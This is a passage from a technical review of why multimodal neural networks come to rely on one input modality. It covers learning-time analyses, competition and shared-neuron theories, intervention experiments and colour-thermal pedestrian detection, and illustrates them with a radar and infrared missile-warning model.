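### How correlation lengthens the delay

The time a weight needs to grow from a small starting size u to roughly 1 is proportional to ln(1/u) divided by its growth rate. For B, the calculation has two parts, because its growth rate changes when the network learns A. With single-number inputs, the ratio of the two learning times is

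t(B) ÷ t(A) = 1 + (|cov(y, A)| − |cov(y, B)|) ÷ |cov(y, B) − cov(y, A) × cov(A, B) ÷ var(A)|,

where y is the correct output, cov means covariance and var means variance. The last term, in the denominator, is the covariance between B and the part of the output that A has not explained.

Suppose that y = A + B, that the standard deviations of A and B are 2 and 1, and that their correlation is r. Then cov(A, B) = 2r, cov(y, A) = 4 + 2r and cov(y, B) = 1 + 2r. The numerator is 3, provided r is at least −0.5. The denominator is

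1 + 2r − (4 + 2r) × 2r ÷ 4 = 1 − r²,

so the ratio is 1 + 3 ÷ (1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Variance in the output that A explains alone | Growth rate of B after the network learns A | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 97.8% | 0.19 | about 17 |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 0.02 | about 152 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | infinite |

At a correlation of 0.9, the weights for B grow quickly at first and then much more slowly. If all weights start at 0.01, those for A grow at a rate of 5.8 and reach 1 after about 0.8 units of time. During that time, the weights for B grow at a rate of 2.8 and reach 0.09. Their rate then falls to 0.19, and they take another 12.5 units to reach 1. With uncorrelated inputs, they would have taken 4.6 units in total.

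During the stall, the network also attributes some of B's contribution to A. At a correlation of 0.9, its total weight on A is 1.45 instead of the correct 1, and this weight falls back only when the network learns B.

With perfect correlation, the network never learns the second modality. In the toy warning model from the first section, the infrared reading was always twice the radar reading, so the two were perfectly correlated. That model had one weight per sensor, and in an attack infrared contributed 1.6 to the score and radar 0.4. Adding a layer gives each sensor two weights. If all the weights start at 0.01, the infrared weights grow about 100-fold during training, to 1. The radar weights grow at half the exponential rate, so they grow only tenfold, to 0.1. Infrared then contributes about 1.99 of the score of 2 and radar about 0.01, which raises the ratio between them from 4 to nearly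 200.

The formula holds somewhat beyond linear networks. In simulations, late-fusion networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, followed it closely when the task was linear. The ratio is also the same for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, apply this analysis to sensor fusion and show how an extra loss can end the stall. They give each sensor its own output and loss alongside the fused one, and add to the fused loss the loss of whichever sensor is furthest from its best achievable result. The neglected encoder can then learn from an error that the other sensor has not already reduced. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, this would raise the growth rate of B's encoder from 0.19 to about 2.8 if the added loss had the same weight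 as the main one.

If A and B were perfectly correlated, the added loss would still train B's encoder, but it would not guarantee that the fused output used B. Once A explains the whole output, no error remains to increase B's weight in the final fused layer. The output could therefore depend mostly on A even if both encoders were good.

### The first modality learned may be the less useful one

The order of learning depends on each input's covariance with the output, which reflects the input's scale as well as how informative it is. Suppose that y = A + 3B, that the inputs are uncorrelated, and that their standard deviations are again 2 and 1. The covariances with the output are 4 for A and 3 for B, so the network learns A first. But A accounts for only 4 of the 13 units of variance in the output, and B accounts for the other 9. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*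 uses the term "superficial modality preference" for cases like this, where the network first learns the modality that contributes less to the output.

A change of units can reverse the order. If engineers record B in units half as large, its readings double and the rule becomes y = A + 1.5B. B's covariance with the output is now 6, so the network learns B first, although the data contain the same information.

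Engineers often rescale inputs to have equal spread, which prevents this mismatch when each modality is a single number, but not always when a modality contains many numbers. A sensor that repeats one measurement across 100 channels has ten times the overall covariance of a sensor that reports it once, so the network learns from it sooner. An infrared image with many similar pixels could have the same advantage over a short list of radar measurements.

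### How a delay becomes permanent

A delay in learning one modality does no lasting harm if the network has plenty of data and trains for long enough. In the linear analysis, the network eventually fits the training data whichever modality it learns first. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* cites theoretical work as showing that a temporary unimodal phase leads to persistent bias, but in linear networks the bias persists only under further conditions.

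Scarce data can cause a late-fusion network to overfit one modality before it learns the other. In the linear study's simulations, each modality consisted of 50 numbers. With 700 training examples, early-fusion and late-fusion networks both ended up more accurate on new examples than a single-modality network could be. With only 70, the late-fusion network learned the faster modality and then began to overfit it. Its error on new examples fell to a minimum and rose again before it had learned the second modality.

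Engineers usually guard against overfitting with early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out examples. Here that version had learned only one modality, so early stopping would make the bias permanent. Training for longer would let the network learn the second modality, but by then it would have overfitted the first and might do worse than a single-modality network. The early-fusion network avoided this problem because, at its lowest held-out error, it had learned from both modalities without much overfitting.

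Limited training time can have the same effect even when data are plentiful. With a correlation of 0.99, a network that learned the first modality in an hour would need more than six days to learn the second. For most of that time the loss would barely change, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that training had finished.

### Depth of fusion

When the modalities are fused at an intermediate layer, the delay depends on how many layers they share. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* tests this on a more realistic task, in which nonlinear networks identify a handwritten digit from two images. Random noise corrupted one of the images in 60% of examples and the other in 20%. The table gives the time taken to learn the second modality divided by the time taken to learn the first, averaged over five training runs. A modality counted as learned once the network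 could identify half of the digits from that image alone.

| Layer at which fusion occurs | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

Shared layers shorten the delay for the same reason as the shared weight v in the small network. Learning the first modality strengthens these layers, which then pass larger updates back to the second encoder. The effect varies a lot between designs. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, had much shorter delays than fully connected ones.

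Early fusion is sometimes riskier than late fusion. In another simulation, the correct output was the first input plus a term that depended on whether two parts of the second input matched. Late-fusion networks always learned to use both inputs. When the first input's values varied widely, early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only that input, because their shared units aligned with the easy signal and never formed the features the harder one required.

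### Other training rules and larger inputs

These calculations assume plain gradient descent, whose steps shrink when the error signal is weak. Some other optimizers, the rules that turn an error signal into weight changes, partly remove this dependence. Muon, for example, makes the update to each weight matrix about the same size in every direction. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that Muon avoids the slow passage from one saddle to the next and learns different components of a task at the same time. In the paper's own analysis of an attention model, an idealised version of Muon reduces the ratio of slow to fast learning times to a roughly constant level.

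Neither result concerns separate sensors, but the toy warning model suggests that the choice of optimizer could determine whether a model relies on both radar and infrared. If every weight took steps of equal size, infrared would end up contributing 1.33 to the score and radar 0.67. Neither could pass the alarm threshold of 1.5 by itself, so an alarm would require both sensors. With the same network and data, plain gradient descent would produce a model that ignores radar, because infrared could easily pass the threshold alone.

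When sensors deliver thousands of numbers, joint training may not have a distinct unimodal phase. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) confirms that small networks stay near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1/u, where u is the starting scale, and then move on quickly. As the number of dimensions grows, however, these separate steps merge into a continuous process. A network with two high-dimensional inputs would probably learn the strong features of both before the weak features of either. Dominance would then depend on how many of the strong features came from each sensor.

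### Random starting weights and modality competition

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem in which chance helps decide the outcome of joint training. They consider a task with K possible answers, each with its own pattern in each modality. Usually both patterns are clear, but in a small share m1 of examples the first modality's pattern is too faint to identify the answer, and in a share m2 the second modality's pattern is too faint.

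Their late-fusion network has several units per answer in each modality, all starting from random weights. For small positive inputs, a unit's output grows as the third power of the input or faster, so a unit that matches its pattern slightly better at the start learns disproportionately faster. With a third power, a match of size g grows at a rate of strength × g², where strength describes how clear the pattern is. A match that starts at size g therefore becomes large after a time of about 1 ÷ (strength × g).

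Suppose that the first modality has a strength of 1.2 and a best starting match of 0.010, while the second has a strength of 1 and a best starting match of 0.015. The first modality's match would take about 83 units of time to grow large, and the second's about 67. When the second's match grows large, the first's has reached only about 0.05. The error for that answer then falls, and the units of the first modality stay close to their starting level for the rest of training. The second modality dominates despite its weaker signal because it happened to start with a better match.

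In a linear network with the same numbers, the modality with the stronger signal would win. Growth is proportional to g instead of g², so the times are ln(1/g) ÷ strength, or 3.8 for the first modality and 4.2 for the second. A 50% head start has little effect because the time depends on the logarithm of g.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, find the same division in a broader theory. In linear networks, the data determine the order of learning because some directions grow faster than others. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their first-layer weights, learning times differ because the units start with different weights. They don't analyse the network in the competition theorem, but that network has a similar growth law. Analyses therefore seem to disagree about whether speed or chance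 determines the dominant modality partly because they study different kinds of network.

The two analyses also make different assumptions about the starting weights. The linear analysis gives both branches starting weights of the same overall size, which is reasonable for wide layers because random differences between weights average out. In the competition theorem, the outcome depends on the single best-matching unit for each answer, so random differences do not average out in the same way.

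### The cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues first prove that a network trained on one modality learns its patterns properly. Its error on new examples is about m1 or m2, the share of examples in which its only modality is unclear. In joint training, by contrast, the network learns each answer mainly from whichever modality wins for that answer. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities that each modality wins, the error of the joint network is approximately

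p1 × m1 + p2 × m2.

If p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.3, m1 = 0.05 and m2 = 0.20, and the network is tested on 1,000 new examples spread evenly over the answers, about 700 of them belong to answers it learned from the first modality. It gets 5% of those wrong, or 35, and 20% of the other 300 wrong, or 60. Its total error rate is therefore 9.5%, compared with 5% for the better single-modality network. If unclear examples occur independently in the two modalities, a network that used both properly would fail only when both were unclear, 1% of the time.

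The joint network makes no errors on its training data, even on examples in which the winning modality is unclear, but what it learns from those examples does not carry over to new ones. Its training record would therefore not reveal this failure.

The theorem about the encoders is weaker than the paper's description of it. It proves that a losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers. The paper likens this to random guessing, but guessing among K equally common answers gives an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 answers, the proved minimum is 1%, while guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. An encoder that failed completely on one answer and was perfect on all the others would have an error of 1/K. The actual error could be much higher, since the reasoning behind the theorem allows a modality to lose on many answers. In an experiment on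 classifying products from text and images, the jointly trained image encoder's accuracy fell to zero for some categories, such as "fabric".

The error formula is a weighted average, so it implies that a joint network can't meaningfully beat the better single-modality network. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since ordinary joint training easily beat both audio and video alone in the AudioSet comparison described earlier. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports results closer to the prediction in a synthetic test with pairs of images, where late fusion beat the stronger single-modality network only when the two modalities were nearly balanced, and then only slightly.

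The theorem also holds only when the number of possible answers is large, so it doesn't cover a warning model that chooses between "attack" and "no attack", though the same head-start effect could occur there.

### Neurons shared between modalities

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* traces the problem to shared neurons in the fusion part of the network rather than to competition between encoders. If a neuron carries both a useful infrared feature and random radar clutter, increasing its weight lets in more clutter, while reducing it loses infrared information. Useful radar features reduce the loss, but the accompanying clutter increases it. If the two effects cancel out, radar gives no net reduction in loss, and the network stops using it.

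The mathematical case begins with a lower bound on the share of neurons that mix modalities. For m modalities it is

m(m − 1) × (size of the smallest encoder's output)² ÷ (total size of all the encoders' outputs)².

With encoders of equal size, the bound already puts half of the neurons in the mixed group for two modalities, rising to two thirds for three and 90% for ten. The share levels off because the denominator grows along with the numerator. The paper describes the increase as quadratic in the number of modalities, which is true of the numerator but not of the share.

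The next theorem states that, as mixing becomes complete, the useful features affected by this interference stop helping to reduce the loss. It depends on a definition of features that cancel each other out, but no pair of features can satisfy that definition. The definition requires at least one of the two features to be informative about the answer, and it also requires their information to add up to zero. The information measure can't be negative, so a total of zero means that neither feature is informative.

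Another theorem is meant to explain why training produces mixed neurons. Gradient updates tend to use only a few independent directions, and the paper argues that this pushes features from different modalities into the same neurons. The theorem bounds the distance between the weights and those directions by γ^(−1/n), where γ measures how mixed the neurons are and n is the number of training steps. The bound is smaller for more mixed neurons, which is supposed to show that training favours them. But after 1,000 steps the bound is 0.998 for γ = 10 and 0.999 for γ = 2, so it hardly distinguishes heavily mixed neurons from slightly mixed ones.

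The mechanism may still be real. The paper's experiments on hospital records and on paired sounds and images of digits give it some support, but they do not prove that it is a cause.

The paper also suggests a different remedy, knowledge distillation, in which the neglected encoder learns to imitate the features of the dominant one. According to the paper, this frees dimensions that the network can use to separate the noise from the useful features and remove it. A more direct version of the method trains the encoders to produce features that an auxiliary network cannot easily classify by modality. That would be a drawback in a warning system, where operators need to trace a detection to a type of sensor.

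### Where the accounts conflict

The analyses conflict most clearly over shared layers. In the linear analysis, sharing helps the slower modality, which benefits from layers the faster one has already strengthened, whereas in the shared-neuron account, sharing causes the neglect. Both could be right about different networks, because the linear analysis concerns how quickly a network learns two useful signals, while the shared-neuron account concerns useful signals entangled with noise. However, the early-fusion networks that failed on the matching task show that sharing can do harm even without noise. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* suggests a trade-off in which earlier fusion reduces the bias but later fusion helps each encoder develop its own features.

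The analyses also differ on whether a neglected modality recovers. A linear network eventually learns it unless the inputs are perfectly correlated, whereas in the competition theorem the neglected modality's encoder is still poor at the end of training. This is partly because the data differ. In the linear example, nearly every training sample contains some error that only the second modality can remove. In the competition theorem, either modality is enough for the great majority of samples, so little error remains once the network has learned one of them. The theorem also covers only a finite number of training steps, so it does not rule out a later recovery.

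Retraining with new random weights could help show whether a modality dominates because the network learns it faster or because the starting weights happened to favor it. If luck plays a large part, the dominant modality should also vary between answers within a single network. Training both branches on the same input is a particularly direct test, since neither branch then has better data. The shared-neuron account predicts instead that the less noisy modality will dominate.

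For radar and infrared, the most relevant difference between the analyses is how they treat redundancy. The shared-error, linear and competition analyses all predict that a model will neglect a modality most when either one would be enough by itself, as radar and infrared are each supposed to be in a real attack. The shared-neuron analysis mainly covers modalities that carry complementary information, so it applies less directly to two sensors that engineers chose because they should agree.

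## Experiments that manipulate the training

Researchers change one part of the training, such as what one encoder receives, and compare the resulting networks. This can help show whether one modality dominates because the network learns it faster or because its encoder happened to start with more favorable random weights.

### The conditional utilization rate

Wu and colleagues needed a way to measure dependence before they could test what causes it. The two branches of their network exchange information through connecting modules, and each branch has its own loss. The branch that receives colour video can therefore reduce its loss by learning from colour or by using depth information from the other branch.

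The conditional utilization rate measures this borrowing. After training, the experimenters replace the other modality's contribution to every connecting module with its average over the training data, which stops the exchange, and then test the branch again. For the colour branch the formula is

utilization of depth given colour = (accuracy with depth information − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with depth information.

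In a network that recognised hand gestures, this rate was 0.63, while the utilization of colour given depth was 0.01. If both branches were 80% accurate while connected, the colour branch would fall to 29.6% without depth information, since (80 − 29.6) ÷ 80 = 0.63, and the depth branch would fall only to 79.2% without colour information. Wu and colleagues define imbalance as the difference between the two rates, here 0.62. An imbalance of zero means that each branch relies equally on the other's information, and a value near 1 or −1 means that almost all the reliance is in one direction.

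Wu and colleagues conclude that this network relied solely on depth and ignored colour almost completely, which slightly overstates the result. In the example, the colour branch alone still recognises about 30% of gestures, while guessing among the 25 gestures would give 4%. The colour branch has learned something, but nothing that improves the depth branch. A rate of 0.01 could also mean that depth already contains everything colour could add.

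*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity. Its rate for one modality is the accuracy of the fused output minus the accuracy of the other modality's own classifier, divided by the accuracy of the fused output. If the fused output is 90% accurate, the sound classifier 88% and the image classifier 60%, the rate for images is (90 − 88) ÷ 90 = 0.02 and the rate for sound is (90 − 60) ÷ 90 = 0.33. These rates can't be compared with the gesture figures, and a modality's rate is negative whenever the other modality's classifier is more accurate than the fused output.

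### Two copies of the same input

In their most informative experiment, Wu and colleagues removed every difference between the modalities by training networks on two identical copies of one input. They compared these with networks trained on two different inputs, using three datasets. The averages below give the size of the imbalance, regardless of which input dominates.

| Task | Inputs | Training examples | Networks trained | Average imbalance, different inputs | Average imbalance, identical inputs |
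|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Coloured and grey images | 60,000 | 80 | 0.3 | About 0 |
| 40 kinds of 3D object | Front and rear views | 9,483 | 27 | 0.1 | About 0 |
| 25 hand gestures | Colour and depth video | 1,050 | 60 | 0.4 | About 0 |

With identical inputs, the average imbalance was about zero, but many individual networks still relied much more on one branch than the other. They favoured each branch about equally often, so the imbalances cancelled out in the average. Neither branch had better data or a different design, so chance must have determined which one dominated, probably through the random starting weights. The learning rate also varied between runs, but it was the same for both branches, so it could affect the size of an imbalance but not its direction.

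Dominance can therefore arise without a difference between the modalities. Such a difference still matters, because the average imbalance moved away from zero when the inputs differed. The object views are an intermediate case. Networks reached 89% accuracy when trained on the front view alone and 88% on the rear view alone, and the average imbalance was only 0.1, so chance probably explains much of the imbalance in individual networks. On this evidence, the speed and luck explanations both hold, in proportions that depend on the data.

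Repeated training runs on other datasets also gave mixed results. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* reports an average gap of 0.268 between the two encoders' accuracy on CREMA-D over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.029. On Twitter15, a set of social media posts, the average was 0.150 and the standard deviation 0.096. The starting weights seem to have little effect on the gap on CREMA-D and a larger effect on Twitter15, but five runs is a small sample, and the gap does not directly measure how much a model relies on each modality.

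The more informative modality does not always dominate. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout paired written digits with recordings of spoken ones. Trained alone, an image network identified 99.0% of test digits and an audio network 88.9%. In joint training, the audio encoder did about as well as it had alone, but the image encoder did much worse than it could have.

If chance can determine which sensor dominates, a test of one trained warning model is weak evidence about the next version. Radar and infrared are closer to the duplicated case than most pairs in this literature, because their readings are supposed to agree about whether an attack is under way.

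### Learning speed and sparse weights

Wu and colleagues think that learning speed is the main cause, and devised a way to track it during training. At each step, they divide the squared size of the gradient for a group of weights by the squared size of the weights. They add up the results separately for the connecting weights, which bring in the other modality, and for the branch's own weights. The conditional learning speed is the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals. If the totals are 6 and 2, it is ln 3, or about 1.1.

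Across the trained networks, differences in learning speed had much the same distribution as imbalances in utilization. Wu and colleagues take this as validation of their hypothesis, but it is fairly weak evidence that the differences in speed cause the imbalances. If a network already depends on depth, training will keep making large updates to the weights that carry depth, so the dependence could be causing the difference in speed.

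Wu and colleagues also directly varied the strength of L1 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes unneeded weights to zero. They tried ten penalty strengths on the object views, training three networks at each. Stronger penalties produced more lopsided networks, and the effect was clear from a strength of 0.00001 upwards.

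The toy warning model suggests why. Its weights, 0.8 for infrared and 0.4 for radar, total 1.2. In an attack, infrared alone could produce the same output with a weight of 1, because radar's readings are smaller and need larger weights for the same effect. An L1 penalty therefore favours dropping radar. The experiment covers only one dataset, but engineers commonly use this penalty to simplify networks and might well add it without thinking about sensor balance.

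### Rebalancing and the coloured digits

If unequal learning causes the problem, then making the network learn from the neglected modality should reduce it. The rebalancing algorithm of Wu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train normally for one pass through the data.
2. After each further normal step, compare the learning speeds of the two modalities.
3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, take five special steps. In these, the neglected modality's branch receives an average of earlier signals from the connecting modules instead of the current ones, so it has to reduce its loss using its own input.
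4. Return to normal steps and compare the speeds again.

As a control, they trained other networks with a random mixture of normal and special steps, without measuring speed. The table gives the percentage of test examples each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Best single-modality network | Ordinary joint training | Random special steps | Rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
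| Digits, coloured and grey | 99.14 | 45.26 | 74.07 | 91.01 |
| 3D objects | 89.34 | 90.09 | 91.36 | 91.37 |
| Gestures, random starting weights | 77.59 | 79.81 | 79.88 | 80.22 |
| Gestures, pretrained on other videos | 78.98 | 83.20 | 82.64 | 83.82 |

The effect in the digit experiment is so large because colour was strongly related to the digit in the training images but only weakly related to it in the test images. A network given only the coloured images scored 41% on the test. The ordinary joint network did barely better, although it also received grey images that were enough on their own for 99% accuracy. It had reached 100% on the training data, where colour usually indicated the correct digit.

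Rebalancing recovered most of the lost accuracy. The grey branch of the rebalanced network was 99.16% accurate by itself, so nearly all of the remaining errors arose when the network averaged the grey branch's prediction with the coloured branch's.

On the other two datasets, joint training already beat the best single-modality network. Rebalancing added 1.3 points on the object dataset, but random special steps did equally well, so measuring the learning speeds brought no benefit there. On the gesture dataset, the gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points were smaller than the variation between runs. Random steps cut the average imbalance on gestures from about 0.4 to 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the speed-guided version, but were no more accurate.

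Other researchers have since found small gains too. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) retested the algorithm on four sets of videos with sound and reported improvements of 0.5 to 1.2 points over ordinary joint training. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with that benchmark, reported gains of 1.2 and 0.9 points on two datasets. In both papers, the comparison network joined the features near the end and had no connecting modules, so the difference in design may account for part of the gain.

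### Helping one encoder harms the other

If encoders compete, strengthening one should weaken the other. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this, perhaps unintentionally, in *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, using the VGGSound dataset, which has about 175,000 training videos and 309 kinds of sound.

They first trained a "teacher" network on each modality alone. They then trained a joint network with an extra loss, the squared distance between an encoder's features and its teacher's, so that the encoder learned to imitate a well-trained one. To judge an encoder, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features. The table shows accuracy on test videos, in percent.

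| Training | Sound encoder | Video encoder | Fused output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality alone | 46.00 | 23.78 | – |
| Ordinary joint training | 43.48 | 15.86 | 49.46 |
| Teacher for sound only | 46.28 | 8.96 | 48.84 |
| Teacher for video only | 40.76 | 24.50 | 49.55 |
| Teachers for both | 46.66 | 24.84 | 53.46 |

Giving the sound encoder a teacher nearly halved the video encoder's accuracy, although the video data had not changed. Giving the video encoder a teacher harmed the sound encoder, though less severely. The shared-error analysis predicts this harm. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between speed and reliance, because the experimenters chose which encoder to help and the other one got worse.

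The video encoder also underfitted its training data, whereas Wang and colleagues had proposed overfitting as a cause. After ordinary joint training, it classified only 34.69% of the training videos correctly, compared with 99.47% after training alone. The joint network as a whole reached 99.9%. The encoder had memorised little because the network could fit the training data without it.

Xu and colleagues retested the method of teaching both encoders and again found a benefit. It produced a gain of 3.5 points on VGGSound, where it was the most accurate of the 17 methods they compared, and gains of 1.0 to 3.0 points on six other datasets.

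Giving each encoder its own loss has a similar effect. On CREMA-D, Huang, Wei and colleagues found that these extra losses raised the video encoder's accuracy from 35.14% to 55.23%, and the fused output's from 66.61% to 70.81%. But separate losses protect a neglected encoder only if it cannot use another encoder's information to reduce its own loss. The gesture network of Wu and colleagues had a loss for each branch and was still lopsided, because its connecting modules gave the colour branch access to depth information.

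### Early deficits with lasting effects

In animals, a temporary defect in one eye during early development can permanently impair its use. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto looked for a similar effect in neural networks in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022). They cut small photographs into left and right halves, fed each half to its own pathway, and added the pathways' features together in the middle of the network. The halves were equally informative on average, so any lasting difference had to come from the experiment.

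For an initial period they blurred the right half by shrinking the picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 180 passes through the data. To find out what each unit in the final layers responded to, they held one half fixed, varied the other, and calculated

(variance caused by left half − variance caused by right half) ÷ (sum of the two).

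A unit scores 0.8 if its output has a variance of 9 when the left half changes and 1 when the right half changes. After normal training, most units scored near zero. After a long enough initial blur, almost all of them responded only to the left half, even after 180 passes with both halves sharp. Accuracy fell much less, because the left half alone was usually enough to recognise the object, so an accuracy test would have missed most of the change.

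In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues kept both halves sharp but took them from different photographs early in training. The units then split into two groups, each responding to one half, and hardly any combined the two. They also trained a video network to classify actions from two frames of the same clip. Pairing frames from unrelated clips for 20 of the 120 training passes lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%, depending on when the mismatched period began. Motion between frames was useful for this task, and a network that processed the frames separately could not make up for losing it.

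These lasting effects conflict with the prediction that a linear network eventually learns the neglected input. Kleinman and colleagues confirmed that linear networks with a hidden layer recover, but their ordinary nonlinear networks did not, at least in the training time allowed. The damage grew with the network's depth, and a shallow linear network had no critical period.

A different training task largely prevented early mismatches from damaging the video network. The network first learned to reconstruct a hidden three quarters of the patches in the two frames from the rest, a task that rewards using one frame to fill in the other. It then learned to classify actions. In missile warning, however, a network that has learned to fill in radar data from infrared may appear to have confirmation from both sensors when its evidence comes from only one.

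*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trials on real pairs of sensors. The models use colour and depth images to look for defects in manufactured goods. The scores below are 100 times the probability that a model rates a defective item as more suspicious than a sound one, so random guessing would score 50.

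| Training | CFM model | EasyNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Colour blurred at first | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| Depth blurred at first | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Both blurred at first | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Both blurred at first, then 200 extra passes | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Both blurred only later | 94.1 | 91.8 |

Blurring the inputs did lasting harm early in training but little harm later. Long and colleagues attribute this to one modality suppressing the other, but the largest drops in performance came from blurring both modalities, which gave neither an advantage. The table is better evidence that early training matters in general than that competition between modalities caused the harm.

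Experiments without any artificial blur address that gap. Huang, Wei and colleagues trained a network on sound and video from CREMA-D. Its video encoder was 35.14% accurate after 50 passes and 35.36% after 100. Slowing down the sound encoder early in training raised the video encoder's accuracy to 49.65%. They then tested four correction methods, applying each either only during the early period of rapid learning or only outside it. Early corrections raised the fused accuracy by 0.4 to 5.3 points, while corrections outside that period changed it by at most 0.8. One of the four methods is their own and was designed for early use, but the other three show the same pattern.

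Doubling the training time with 50 extra passes is not enough to tell permanent neglect from slow recovery. In the linear analysis, the delay can be far longer than that when the modalities are highly correlated.

A head start for the weaker modality can also change the outcome. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, trained the CREMA-D encoders separately before joint training. The sound encoder always had five passes. The final network was 60.1% accurate when the video encoder had one pass and 81.3% accurate when it had 100. Some of this gain may come from the extra training. Their theory, an extension of the competition theorem, predicts that too long a head start would make video dominant.

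This need not contradict Kleinman and colleagues, who warn against training encoders separately and joining them later, because the two studies measured different things. A network can become much more accurate because both encoders are good, even if none of its units learn to relate one modality to the other.

### Coincidences in small datasets

All of these experiments intervene in how a network learns, but the data sample alone can cause a network to neglect a modality, even when the task requires both. Makino et al. (2023), in *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling*, use "incidental correlation" to mean a link between an input and the answer that exists in a small sample only by coincidence.

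Suppose a network must answer "yes" when a feature of the first input matches a feature of the second, so that neither input is useful alone. The two inputs also have 20 irrelevant yes/no features between them. With only ten training examples, a given irrelevant feature has about a 5.5% chance of agreeing with the answer in at least eight, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 68%. A network could get most of the training answers right by learning that feature, which would leave little error to train it to compare the inputs. With 100 examples, the chance that any of the 20 agrees at least 80 times is below one in ten million.

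Makino et al. built artificial data in which every input influenced the answer, so a network had to use all of them to predict well. Small samples nevertheless contained incidental correlations that made them look more like data from a process with false shortcuts, and networks trained on them neglected modalities. Makino et al. found the same problem in two tasks that combine images with language. They also propose a warning sign for engineers, which uses a model that represents the data through a hidden common factor. The more the data change the model's initial assumptions about that factor, the more severe the incidental correlation.

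The straightforward remedy is to collect more data, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers can simulate as many attacks as they like, which removes coincidences between individual examples. More simulations do not remove a regularity that the simulator puts into every example, such as a radar track that always follows the plume after the same interval.

### Larger models and the order of training

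Most of the networks in these experiments were small, and their training sets ranged from about 1,000 examples to 175,000. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have tested rebalancing methods mainly on traditional networks and relatively small datasets, although competition between modalities also occurs in large models that handle both text and images.

One large experiment gives a reason not to train the modalities entirely separately. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models on a trillion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data, covering language, image understanding and image generation. Training on the three in separate stages gave worse results on visual tasks than training on all of them together, in all six possible orders. Mixing in 12.5% of earlier material at each stage helped only a little. The models trained in stages had no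 final joint stage, unlike those of Tang and colleagues, and forgetting probably caused part of their loss in performance. The experiment does not show that the jointly trained models used their modalities evenly.

The position of each modality in the input can matter as much as the order in which the network learns them. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to learn from examples in their input. When a network trained on one modality before receiving the second, the first had more influence on its performance. When it trained on both from the start, the second had more influence, because each label came directly after that modality's data and was easier to link to it. The position of the radar data in the input sequence might therefore affect which sensor a fused warning model relies on.

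Small test sets also cannot reveal rare failures. The gesture data include 482 test clips, and a network that classified all of them correctly could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a warning system that makes one judgement a minute would make about nine errors a day.

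## Studies of paired physical sensors

Much of the evidence so far comes from sound with video or text with images. Pairs of sensors that observe the same physical scene are more like radar and infrared, and researchers have trained many networks on such pairs for driving, surveillance and mapping. One sensor often dominates in these networks too, but there is no general rule about which, and the dominant sensor in a given pair can change with the data.

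### Pedestrians and body heat

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so people stand out by day and by night, whereas a colour camera needs light. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, examined how this affects KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR, three standard collections of paired colour and thermal images. Both cameras show pedestrians by day, but at night mainly the thermal camera does. The collections contain no scenes where a person is visible in colour but not in thermal, so a network could learn to treat a missing heat signature as proof that nobody is there.

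To test this, Kim and colleagues built ROTX-MP, a set of 1,000 image pairs in which the colour camera shows people whom the thermal camera does not. In 737 pairs, the people are behind glass, which blocks thermal radiation. In the other 263, people in heat-insulating clothing, such as firefighters' gear, appear next to people dressed normally. The table gives average precision, which rises towards 100 as a detector finds more of the people and makes fewer false detections.

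| Detector | ROTX-MP, trained on KAIST | ROTX-MP, trained on CVC-14 | ROTX-MP, trained on FLIR | Ordinary FLIR test, trained on FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion | 36.95 | 8.80 | 13.21 | 75.85 |
| Cross-modality Fusion Transformer (CFT) | 3.64 | 8.58 | 5.28 | 84.10 |
| MBNet | 18.88 | – | – | – |
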